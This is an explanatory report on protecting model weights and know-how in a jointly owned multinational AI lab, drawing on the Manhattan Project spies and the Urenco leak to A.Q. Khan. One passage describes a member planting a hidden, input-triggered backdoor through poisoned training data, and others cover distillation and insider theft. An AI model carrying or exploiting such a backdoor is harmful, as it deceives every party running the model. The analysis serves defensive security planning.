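# Espionage and weight security inside a multinational AI lab

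## What a jointly owned AI lab would have to protect, and from whom

A multinational AI lab is a research organization that several governments fund, staff and govern together to build advanced AI models. No such lab exists yet at the frontier of the field, where a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable systems. A joint lab's member states are the governments that take part in it, and the host state is the member whose territory holds a given building or data centre. Members that distrust one another would own the same secrets, and some would have reasons to take more than their agreed share. Evidence on how the lab could prevent this is indirect and comes from older shared projects such as the wartime atomic bomb and the F-35 fighter, from written proposals, and from security research on today's AI companies.

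The proposals differ mainly over membership. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* is at one extreme, with a plan for a single, highly secure facility that would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI development. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, suggested a similar arrangement in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, under which states would permit very high-risk AI only inside an international joint lab. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to back one lab together, while Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a US-led partnership of allies among its four options. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses the satellite consortium Intelsat as its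 model, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has called for a "CERN for AI". Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, would leave out both superpowers and unite the "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing capacity but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, propose an "Airbus for AI" that would give its base models away. Such a lab would not need to keep its finished models secret, but it would still have to protect them from tampering.

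### Weights and know-how

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training software starts with more or less random weights, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who copies the trained weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model, retrain it for other purposes and remove its safeguards.

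Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from roughly $0.5 billion in 2025, though they warn that the method behind these figures is shaky. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Know-how is what a lab has learned about producing model weights, including which data to use and in what proportions, which training methods still work at large scale, and which promising ideas failed. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, call it algorithmic insight and consider it far harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

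Because of this physical difference, locks protect the weights better than they protect training recipes. Nobody can memorize two terabytes, and very few people need direct access to the file, so a lab can keep it encrypted in one or two buildings and let everyone else query the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that security staff from several AI companies helped to shape, would also physically limit how fast data can leave the rooms where the weights are in use, so that a thief who got past every other defence still couldn't get the file out. A training recipe may fit in a sentence, and the people who work with it have to know it. A search at the door can't stop a researcher from leaving with the knowledge that a certain approach fails, which could save the next employer months of work.

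The distinction between weights and know-how may become less clear. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft chiefly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. A thief who copied the weights of a model that can do such research could use it to rediscover the lab's know-how, so securing the weights would then protect much of that know-how too.

### Four things a hostile member could do

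Thiergart and colleagues want to protect assets including the models, the research and software behind them, the data that goes into them and the answers they produce. Each can be abused in a different way, and a defence against one kind of abuse may offer no protection against another.

Most security planning focuses on preventing someone from copying the weights, but a person can steal know-how without any access to them. The best-known recent case involved know-how. A former CIA officer told senators that an engineer had taken AI secrets from Google for China and then used them to build a company (Macias, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*, 2026).

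A member could also exploit its legitimate access. The standard technique is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This is the judgment of American politicians about a rival, and the size of the effect is debatable, but distillation does work and would be especially hard for a joint lab to prevent. Companies can close the accounts of customers who seem to be distilling their models, but a joint lab could not easily cut off a member state that has paid for access. A cap on outgoing data tight enough to hold back two terabytes of weights would still let through many pages of useful text.

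Altering the model is the only one of these threats that doesn't require taking anything out of the lab. Someone who can slip material into the training data may be able to plant a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. Every member that later ran the model would be exposed to that behaviour, and only the member that planted it would know it was there.

### How strong an attacker

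*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts defences into five security levels by the kind of attacker each can probably stop. Most later work on the subject uses this scale.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state intelligence services |
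| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the most capable attacker could mount an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker could also draw on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. They expect such an attacker to try insiders, doctored hardware, break-ins and network attacks, among other routes.

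Whether any lab can hold out against this is disputed. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead advises defending against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, without trying to make a lab proof against a superpower. It argues that closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme focus and would deprive a country of the multinational talent on which its top companies now depend. A company would find that loss hard to avoid, and a joint lab could not avoid it, because every employee is a foreigner to most of the owners.

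Membership also determines how capable an inside attacker could be. In a US–China lab like the one Goldstein and Salib propose, two of the states best able to mount an SL5 operation would have their own people on staff. The bridge powers have capable intelligence services too, but by most estimates the SL5 attackers would be outside their lab, which makes the internal problem easier, though still hard. RAND's scale puts insiders at SL3, alongside criminal gangs. That suits a disgruntled or bribed employee, but it doesn't quite fit one whom a member government has placed in the lab and whom its intelligence service directs and equips. Such an employee combines the access of an SL3 insider with the resources of an SL4 or SL5 attacker.

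### The threat to single-country labs in 2026

AI companies already treat foreign intelligence services as a practical problem. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). The House's China committee had heard much the same a month earlier, though some people there cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026).

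The companies' own spending on security is probably better evidence than testimony, since they bear the cost. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation published in November 2026. OpenAI has hired people from the CIA, and turnstiles and "tented spaces" now close off some areas of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. In its filing to go public, Anthropic also disclosed that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

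It is unclear how much these services have obtained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, though other breaches had become public, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a state that copied a rival's weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might never notice.

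### When the adversary is also an owner

All of these defences depend on a single friendly government. OpenAI can hire former CIA officers because the CIA has no reason to steal from it for a foreign power. If a joint lab did the same, one member's former intelligence officers would be watching the other members' scientists, and those members would reasonably ask who the officers still talked to.

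Vetting, the background investigation of a person before access to secrets, is difficult in a jointly owned lab. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks to weights and other intellectual property, because a single compromised person could take years of research in minutes. It discusses extending national security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, as well as a lighter investigation that borrows parts of the clearance process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence services. It is hard to say what that check would mean for employees whom a government has seconded, or loaned, to an international body, since they are there because of their tie to a foreign government.

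Thiergart and colleagues designed a five-tier vetting system that a single organization could run. Its chief security officer or site security manager accredits the secure areas, and only people in the highest tier may enter them without an escort. They call this the closest a private body can come to government clearance, and they list as an open question whether it is strong enough without a government's help. A company in California would obviously turn to the US government for that help. In a joint lab, any government that knows enough about a candidate to be useful also has an interest in the outcome, and an intelligence service that has recruited one of its own nationals will not tell the lab.

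The law also protects a joint lab less than it protects a company. A company that catches a thief can go to the local police and courts. If an employee of a joint lab takes files home on his own government's orders, he may have committed a serious crime in the host state but no crime in his own, which may refuse to extradite him. The other members are then left with a diplomatic dispute against a government that has a vote in the lab's decisions.

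Ordinary lab security also depends on a line between inside and outside. Under the SL5 draft, secret material stays in "red zones", and "black zones" have no network path to it. A joint lab's member states are on both sides of that line, because their auditors, board members and loaned engineers have work to do in the red zones but report to ministries outside them. Rules that require two people to be present for sensitive work are much less effective if both come from the same member state.

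Joint owners would also want proof that the weights are secure. A company can simply assert this, and its shareholders will mostly take its word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers treaties between rivals, concludes that another party must be able to verify that the weights are secure against insiders. It adds that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. Each member of a joint lab would demand the same verification, but every check the lab allowed would bring another group of people close to the weights.

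### Why steal from a lab one partly owns

A member already has some right to what the lab makes, so its motives for stealing need explaining. No such lab exists, so these motives can only be inferred, but the terms of joint ownership suggest several.

If the members had agreed to keep the model out of weapons work, or to require a vote before anyone retrained it, a government with a private copy and its own chips could ignore those rules. If the partnership ended, a member that left with the weights and the recipes would restart months or years ahead of one that had kept its word. The copy would also be valuable to outsiders. Abecassis and colleagues concede that frontier computing power in practice means American-made chips, so a bridge power short of chips would hold something that an outsider with plenty of them might badly want.

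Insurance is probably the most common motive, because a government can want it without wishing its partners harm. Abecassis and colleagues base their whole case for a joint lab on the fear of being cut off. States that rely on American or Chinese models risk degraded service, withheld capabilities or a complete loss of access. But if a joint lab keeps its weights in one country, the other members depend on the host in much the same way. A cautious defence ministry might want a hidden copy in case the host's government or policy changes.

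Members also have reasons not to steal a model. It would soon be outdated, running it at scale takes many chips, and a member that is caught could lose access to everything the lab makes next. These deterrents work best while the partnership is healthy, because a member that expects to leave has much less to lose.

### Security in the published proposals

In the CIGI paper *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) treat security as one of the central design questions. They consider how to protect proprietary research parameters and prevent unauthorized access or leaks, along with contingency measures for threats that advanced AI might pose to the world. They look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, for operating rules. The comparison is useful for a model that could do harm if it escaped, but less useful against a co-owner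 that copies the weights, because containment rules deal mainly with accidents and the copying would be deliberate.

The memo by Abecassis and colleagues, often called the Oxford blueprint, says very little about espionage or weight security, and the dangers it describes come almost entirely from outside the membership. It says the partnership should minimize its use of computing power that non-members own or host, because a foreign provider might inject vulnerabilities, manipulate the model's behaviour or cut the supply. Better hardware security might ease that worry in time. The memo leans toward openness among members, who could regularly share research findings. Any agreement must protect the intellectual property that partners bring and also provide for sharing what they develop together, including "industrial secrets". The requirement to do both is more demanding than it looks because,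 as the memo notes, leading labs rely on trade secrets far more than on patents, and a trade secret, unlike a patent, stops protecting its owner once it becomes public.

The proposal allows for different grades of membership, from founders to research partners, and mentions national security risks as a factor to take into account. It also expects that members with differing strategic interests would find it harder to withhold the technology from others, and treats this as an advantage. However, those differing interests also create most of the motives for theft.

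The memo deliberately leaves the terms of access open. The founders might license the models, run them centrally on the members' behalf, release them to the public or combine these options, and Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing only as an illustration. Much of the security problem depends on that choice. If a licence gives each member a copy of the weights, the members have no need to steal them from one another, but the weights are only as secure as the most careless member's copy. If the lab keeps the weights and sells only the models' outputs, it needs a secure facility to store them, and the members have to agree on which of their countries will host it.

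## The wartime atomic bomb project: Soviet agents and the end of British-American sharing

The best-known precedent for a secret laboratory shared between governments is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. Soviet agents deeply infiltrated it during the war, and soon afterwards the United States cut Britain off from most of its atomic work for over a decade. The dates only partly support the conclusion that the spies ended the partnership.

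### The bargain at Quebec

Britain started ahead. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235, a rare, easily split form of the metal, would make an extremely powerful bomb. By September 1941 Churchill's government had decided to build one. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British then showed no enthusiasm for President Roosevelt's offer of a joint project, partly because they thought their own science was better. A year later they badly needed American help, because Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. By then the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, who saw little reason to let British scientists in.

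Roosevelt and Churchill settled the matter in August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. Churchill agreed to let the American president decide what share of any postwar commercial benefit was fair for Britain. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes over what the agreement meant.

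The two leaders also set different levels of access to information. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange ideas freely with those in the other country working on the same part of the problem. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, however, the committee had to approve a separate arrangement for each exchange. The agreement did not cover vetting, which the agencies running the project worked out for themselves.

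### Groves's compartments

Groves relied mainly on compartmentalization, the practice of dividing secret work so that each person learns only what their task requires. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the Army organized employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. It divided plant blueprints so that nobody could infer much from the sheets they were given, and it had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another. In June 1943 Groves agreed with the heads of the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, on which topics the two laboratories could discuss and who could discuss them. They could discuss the most sensitive matters only when the Los Alamos director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, or a specially chosen group leader visited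 Chicago.

This kept most employees from learning anything worth stealing. About 200,000 people took part in the three countries' atomic work. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the American programme, estimated that only a few hundred of them could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information.

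Many scientists hated compartmentalization. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, largely because of it. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed by eighteen months the realization that uranium-235 could be produced in bomb quantities, because the people who held the two halves of the answer could not talk to each other. Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics and had no way to test that figure. Groves believed that people worked faster when they stuck to their own jobs. British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought compartmentalization already made efficient work impossible, and they soon found that the Americans were also using it as an excuse to withhold information from Britain. A jointly owned AI lab could expect the same dispute, since a partner denied access cannot easily tell whether the rule is there for security or as a pretext for withholding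 information it is owed.

Los Alamos allowed freer discussion than the rest of the project. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where scientists could discuss the laboratory's problems. Groves complained that the talks covered too much of the project as a whole. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, they compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the other sites, although Los Alamos needed this information.

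The compromise made sense for the physics, because people solving a problem together need to know what it is. It also gave the widest access to the people best able to understand what they heard and pass it on, including one who was working for the Soviet Union.

### Klaus Fuchs and Britain's word

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. Peierls recruited him in 1941 for the British bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, and vouched for him. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, note that the authorities cleared him despite concerns within MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The British already had a Gestapo report that he was a Communist, but officials discounted it because it came from a hostile government. Fuchs also seems to have started work before he was fully vetted. *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*,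 a blog essay critical of Peierls's own account, dates his start to May 1941 and his full clearance to some months later.

Fuchs reached the United States in late 1943 with the British mission, the scientists Britain sent under the Quebec Agreement. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235, and was one of three Britons with complete access to that work at Columbia University. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and joined the theoretical division under Hans Bethe, who later said Fuchs "knew everything we did". He gave the Soviet Union extensive written data on gaseous diffusion and the work at Los Alamos, and kept passing information after the war from Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, where he headed theoretical physics.

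The Americans relied almost completely on British assurances. British officials assured Groves that their security service had cleared every member of the mission, and the Army never asked the FBI to investigate any of them. The Army also had written British assurances about Fuchs and two other scientists. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that the Army did not ask about the evidence behind these assurances because the United Kingdom was a sovereign nation. This reliance continued after the war. By 1947 American law required an FBI investigation of anyone with access to restricted atomic data. But when Fuchs returned that November for a conference on declassification, the new Atomic Energy Commission cleared him about two weeks after a British official asked. Its general manager explained in 1950 that the commission accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries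 accepted American ones.

An American investigation might not have caught Fuchs either. He had spent most of his life in Germany, where investigators could not have questioned his old neighbours and teachers during the war. Groves was also willing to overrule his own investigators when he wanted someone enough. An Army counterintelligence officer suggested several ways to deal with Oppenheimer's Communist associations, including replacing him, but Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared on the grounds that he was "absolutely essential to the project".

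American codebreakers exposed Fuchs through Venona, a programme that decrypted wartime Soviet cables. One cable referred to a secret report passed on in June 1944, and in August 1949 the FBI obtained a copy of the report and found that Fuchs had written it. Another cable showed that the same source had travelled to Chicago in late 1944. Fuchs had made that trip, but Peierls, the other main suspect, had not. The intercepts were secret and could not be used as evidence, so the prosecution depended on Fuchs's confession to an MI5 interrogator. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in March 1950. MI5 had watched him for several months in 1947 but found nothing because, as Kassimeris and Price explain, he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

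### The other agents

Allan Nunn May, a secret Communist who was British by birth, joined the British project in 1942, and Britain again vouched for him to the Americans. From 1943 he worked in Montreal with the Anglo-Canadian team. He visited the Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems of producing plutonium, the other material a bomb can be made from. Soviet officers in Canada sought him out, and he gave them a written report and tiny samples of two kinds of uranium. He was exposed by papers that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, took from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa when he defected in September 1945. Nunn May confessed in February 1946 and received a ten-year sentence. The damage he did is debatable: British official historians found that he had no contact with weapon information, while the congressional staff thought it prudent to assume that he had passed on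 nearly everything he knew.

The Americans had cleared the other three themselves. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist at Los Alamos, had joined the Young Communist League at 16. He worked on moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the bomb's core, and supplied sketches of them and a diagram of the bomb. Because the project was compartmentalized, he didn't know he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife told him, and she had heard it from the Soviet network that wanted to recruit him. But Greenglass couldn't supply the mathematics of the lenses when a Soviet official asked for it, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked him the least useful of the agents it knew about. He was arrested after Fuchs, who had been arrested earlier, described his courier, Harry Gold, to the FBI and Gold led investigators to Greenglass.

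Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old Harvard graduate when he gave a Soviet contact a report on Los Alamos and the names of its key scientists. The codebreakers later read a Soviet cable of November 1944 that gave his full name. He was never prosecuted, and he spent the later part of his career as a biophysicist in Cambridge. George Koval, also American-born, had trained with Soviet military intelligence before the US Army drafted him and sent him to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He left for the Soviet Union in 1948, and his role became widely known only in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous award. The 1951 congressional study lists neither man among the proven spies, so even a careful official count made after the event was too low.

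Three of these five agents therefore passed American checks and two passed British ones. Trusting a partner's vetting let in the most damaging of the five, but the Army's own vetting did no better. The Soviet Union was an ally at the time, and much of the security effort went into keeping out German, Italian and Japanese agents. Groves also put finishing the bomb ahead of everything else, including clearances.

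### How much time the Soviet Union saved

Estimates made soon after Fuchs's arrest of how much time espionage had saved the Soviet bomb programme range from about one year to ten. Oppenheimer and Groves each thought that Fuchs might have brought the Soviet bomb forward by about a year. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the combined effect of Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo at 18 months or more. Pontecorvo was an Italian-born physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950 and may or may not have spied before that. William Laurence, the *New York Times* science writer, was convinced that Fuchs had saved the Soviet programme at least three years and perhaps ten.

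None of these people had seen Soviet records, and all were guessing how long the work would have taken without help. The committee's staff reasoned from what the Americans had spent on mistakes. The United States had built three kinds of plant to make uranium-235 because nobody knew which would work best, and gaseous diffusion proved far superior. Fuchs had worked on that method, so Soviet planners could skip much of the expensive trial and error. The lower estimates fit better with what many atomic scientists were saying in public, that the bomb had no single secret, only technical and industrial barriers. Laurence's estimate of ten years is hard to reconcile with that view, which implies that a design helps only a country that can also find the uranium and build the plants, and that stolen papers shorten those jobs much less than the design work.

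The time a rival gained from stolen AI research would likewise depend on whether ideas or computing power had been holding it back.

### Agents of an outsider

All five agents worked for a state outside the partnership. Fuchs came in with the British mission, but he took nothing for Britain and deceived its government as badly as the American one. The wartime case is therefore good evidence about the risk that a partner lets in an outsider's spy by mistake, but much weaker evidence about the central worry for a joint AI lab, which is that one member will steal from the others.

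The Fuchs case shows how easily Britain could have placed its own spy at Los Alamos. The British vouched for Fuchs in good faith, and the Americans accepted the assurance without checking it. If Britain had knowingly sent an intelligence officer with a physics degree, the same assurance would have got him in. The British had little reason to try, since their scientists could already see almost everything there. In a letter written before Fuchs was exposed, Oppenheimer said that the British mission had complete access to all information and reports at Los Alamos, even in areas where its members did no work.

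### Did the spies end the sharing?

| Date | Spy cases | Sharing with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Gouzenko defects in Ottawa | Wartime terms still apply |
| November 1945 | Leaders know of the Canadian ring; the public does not | The US, Britain and Canada sign a promise of "full and effective cooperation" |
| February 1946 | The ring becomes public; Nunn May confesses | Congress is considering an atomic energy bill |
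| April 1946 | | Talks on a new agreement break down; senators add a secrecy clause to the bill |
| August 1946 | | President Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| January 1948 | | A limited arrangement replaces the Quebec Agreement |
| February 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs | Talks on closer cooperation stop |
| July 1958 | | A new treaty restores nuclear sharing |

The argument that espionage ended British-American sharing rests mainly on events in the spring of 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under civilian control at first allowed some international exchange of scientific information. Public alarm over a Soviet spy ring in Canada turned the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" into one on "Control of Information", and the final law, known as the McMahon Act, allowed the death penalty for betraying restricted data. Groves already wanted the bill changed,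 and Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that Groves himself leaked the spy story to the press. The ring didn't worry him much, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought really important, but the news badly hurt the scientists and senators who wanted less secrecy.

However, the leaders who promised full cooperation in November 1945 already knew about the Canadian spy ring, and the talks that followed failed for other reasons. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, gives those reasons and does not mention spies. Britain had announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted whether they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also argued that the UN Charter would oblige them to register a new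 agreement, which might upset negotiations on international control of the bomb. When Prime Minister Attlee protested, Truman replied that by "full and effective cooperation" he had meant only basic science, not the design and operation of plants.

That is close to the limit set at Quebec, which already required special approval to share plant designs. During the war, both sides had a reason to go beyond that limit. After the war, Britain wanted the knowledge that the Americans had agreed to share only case by case. Many Americans also believed that their country alone had the secret of the bomb and should keep it, and they would have resisted sharing even without a spy in Ottawa.

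Congress passed the McMahon Act in 1946 without knowing what Roosevelt had promised Britain at Quebec, and learned the terms only in 1947. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes McMahon telling Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if senators had seen the agreement. He may have been partly being polite to a disappointed ally, though his remark is often taken as proof that secrecy between the branches of the American government wrecked the partnership. When members of Congress did see the terms, they were unhappy that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs and was receiving half the uranium from the Congo while the American programme ran short. They did not ask to revive the old deal. The arrangement of January 1948, known as the modus vivendi, removed the veto, gave the United States most of the available uranium and allowed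 the two countries to exchange information in nine agreed areas.

A joint AI lab could face the same problem. A president or prime minister can sign a secret protocol giving partners access to the weights, but a legislature that doesn't know about the protocol, or has never accepted it, can make that access a crime.

Fuchs's arrest did more direct damage. The first Soviet test in 1949 had ended the American monopoly, and Britain was pressing for complete collaboration, including on weapons. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, wrote that after the arrest the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". Brown thinks the chance of a joint programme was already small, since the modus vivendi had given Washington most of what it wanted. The defection of Donald Maclean in 1951 was another blow. Maclean had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington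 from 1944 to 1948, and had told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain would build its own bomb. The Soviet Union had therefore had a source close to the partnership's governing body as well as in its laboratories, and compartmentalization at Los Alamos would not have affected Maclean's access.

Without the spies, the United States would probably still have withheld plant designs in 1946. The law might have been milder, and the talks of 1949 and 1950 might have led to some agreement. The spies therefore seem to have had a smaller effect than popular accounts suggest, though not a trivial one.

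### The bomb Britain rebuilt

The McMahon Act could stop Americans from sharing new information, but British scientists could still use what they already knew. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and other veterans of the British mission worked on the programme. They based their plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core, on the weapon the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. Britain tested it off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

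The British mission's members had learned the bomb's design legitimately, as partners, and they took that knowledge home when their postings ended. Britain lacked the plants, consistent with the division made at Quebec, and had to develop much of the industrial side for itself. It took more than five and a half years to get from the decision to the test, longer than the whole Manhattan Project, so the cut-off delayed the British bomb but did not prevent it. If the American aim was to remain the only Western country with nuclear weapons, the law probably worked against that aim, because distrust of Washington was one of the reasons Britain decided to build its own bomb.

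This is the closest the wartime project came to a partner leaving with the shared secrets, and a joint AI lab could expect the same when researchers go home after a few years. The comparison is imperfect because a country with trained bomb designers still needed uranium, reactors and a separation plant, while one with trained AI researchers might be able to buy or rent many of the chips it needed.

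Cooperation never stopped entirely. In WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, a British participant in the postwar talks recalled the Act as a considerable shock but said that work continued in fields that interested the Americans, especially raw materials and intelligence. Wider sharing returned when American interests changed. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and American officials felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower to propose pooling the two countries' efforts. That November Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, which left the United States with less to protect by withholding information. Britain had also introduced more intrusive vetting for atomic work after the Fuchs case, partly to reassure Washington, but it remained cut off for years afterward. On 3 July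 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allows them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

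## Urenco: centrifuge secrets lost from a three-nation project

In March 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to enrich uranium together. Their joint company, Urenco, still supplies nuclear power stations. Much of the technology in Pakistan's bomb programme also came from Urenco, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors for three and a half years.

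Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning a uranium gas very fast in a tall, thin rotor. The slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, and the gas nearer the middle, which is a little richer in uranium-235, goes on to the next machine. A plant with enough centrifuges can make reactor fuel, which is three to five per cent uranium-235, or bomb material, which is around 90 per cent.

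### The Treaty of Almelo

The treaty gave each country the right to an equal share (UK government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervised the work. Its decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a licence, an export or a transfer of information outside the three countries. The members also promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. This promise applied to the Netherlands and West Germany as well as to outsiders, since neither had nuclear weapons.

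Each of the three governments named an agency to protect the project's secrets on its own territory, under a common classification policy and agreed minimum standards, rather than creating a joint security service. Visitors from another member country needed written accreditation from their own government. If there was a leak, or reasonable suspicion of one, the agency had to tell the country the secrets came from, or the Joint Committee if the work was joint, "without delay". Only the country where the loss happened could investigate and prosecute it. A member could leave after ten years with a year's notice, but its duties to protect secrets continued until the three agreed on new terms.

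Each country brought its own organizations into the project, and these hired subcontractors. The Dutch company, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), gave work to FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam owned by a large industrial group. A German design could therefore reach a private Dutch firm, where neither the German nor the British government controlled who read it.

### A translator with the wrong clearance

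FDO hired Khan in May 1972. He had studied at Delft and earned a doctorate at Leuven in Belgium. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* describes a very light security check, in which he filled out a questionnaire and said he planned to become a Dutch citizen soon. The Dutch also asked the Belgian security service about him, but the inquiry turned up nothing.

A more thorough check might not have found anything either. *Part 1* (2021), the first in a series of posts that draw on original documents about Khan, summarizes a British government file on the case. According to the file, there were no grounds to believe that he was collecting information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. His motive seems to have appeared two years after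 his check, when nobody was vetting him again, whereas Fuchs had been a Communist for years before anyone vetted him.

The British file contains two accounts of Khan's clearance that are hard to reconcile. In one, he was cleared only for "restricted" material, the lowest grade, but worked on secret Urenco papers because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared for secret material, but nobody told the Joint Committee, which had to approve anyone from outside the three countries, and a security officer had to retire over the failure. In both accounts, Britain and West Germany never got the vote they were entitled to.

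In late 1974 UCN asked Khan to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He also spent several days in a part of the Almelo site called the "brain box", and someone saw him in the production area with a writing pad. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translations. Reading secret papers was his job, so he didn't have to break in to get them. Compartmentalization does little to limit what a translator sees when several departments send him their documents.

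### Warnings, and four years of silence

Khan asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings for him and offered some of them trips to Pakistan. Frits Veerman, an FDO technician and photographer, had seen sensitive papers at Khan's home. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member of the Dutch lower house, said in a 2006 debate that Veerman had warned FDO's managers many times. Veerman lost his job, and it took until 2020 for the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority to recognize what he had done.

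In 1975 a security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had Khan moved off centrifuge work. A limited inquiry found no reason to do more, and in December Khan left for Pakistan. By then Pakistan was already seeking centrifuge equipment. In August S. A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, had contacted a Dutch company about high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors.

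Dutch authorities probably heard from Veerman directly soon afterwards. The Dutch government's *Overzicht documenten*, a list of records for a review of how the state treated him, includes a police report from June 1976 and a security service note on a conversation that September. The other person's name does not appear in the titles, but it was most likely Veerman.

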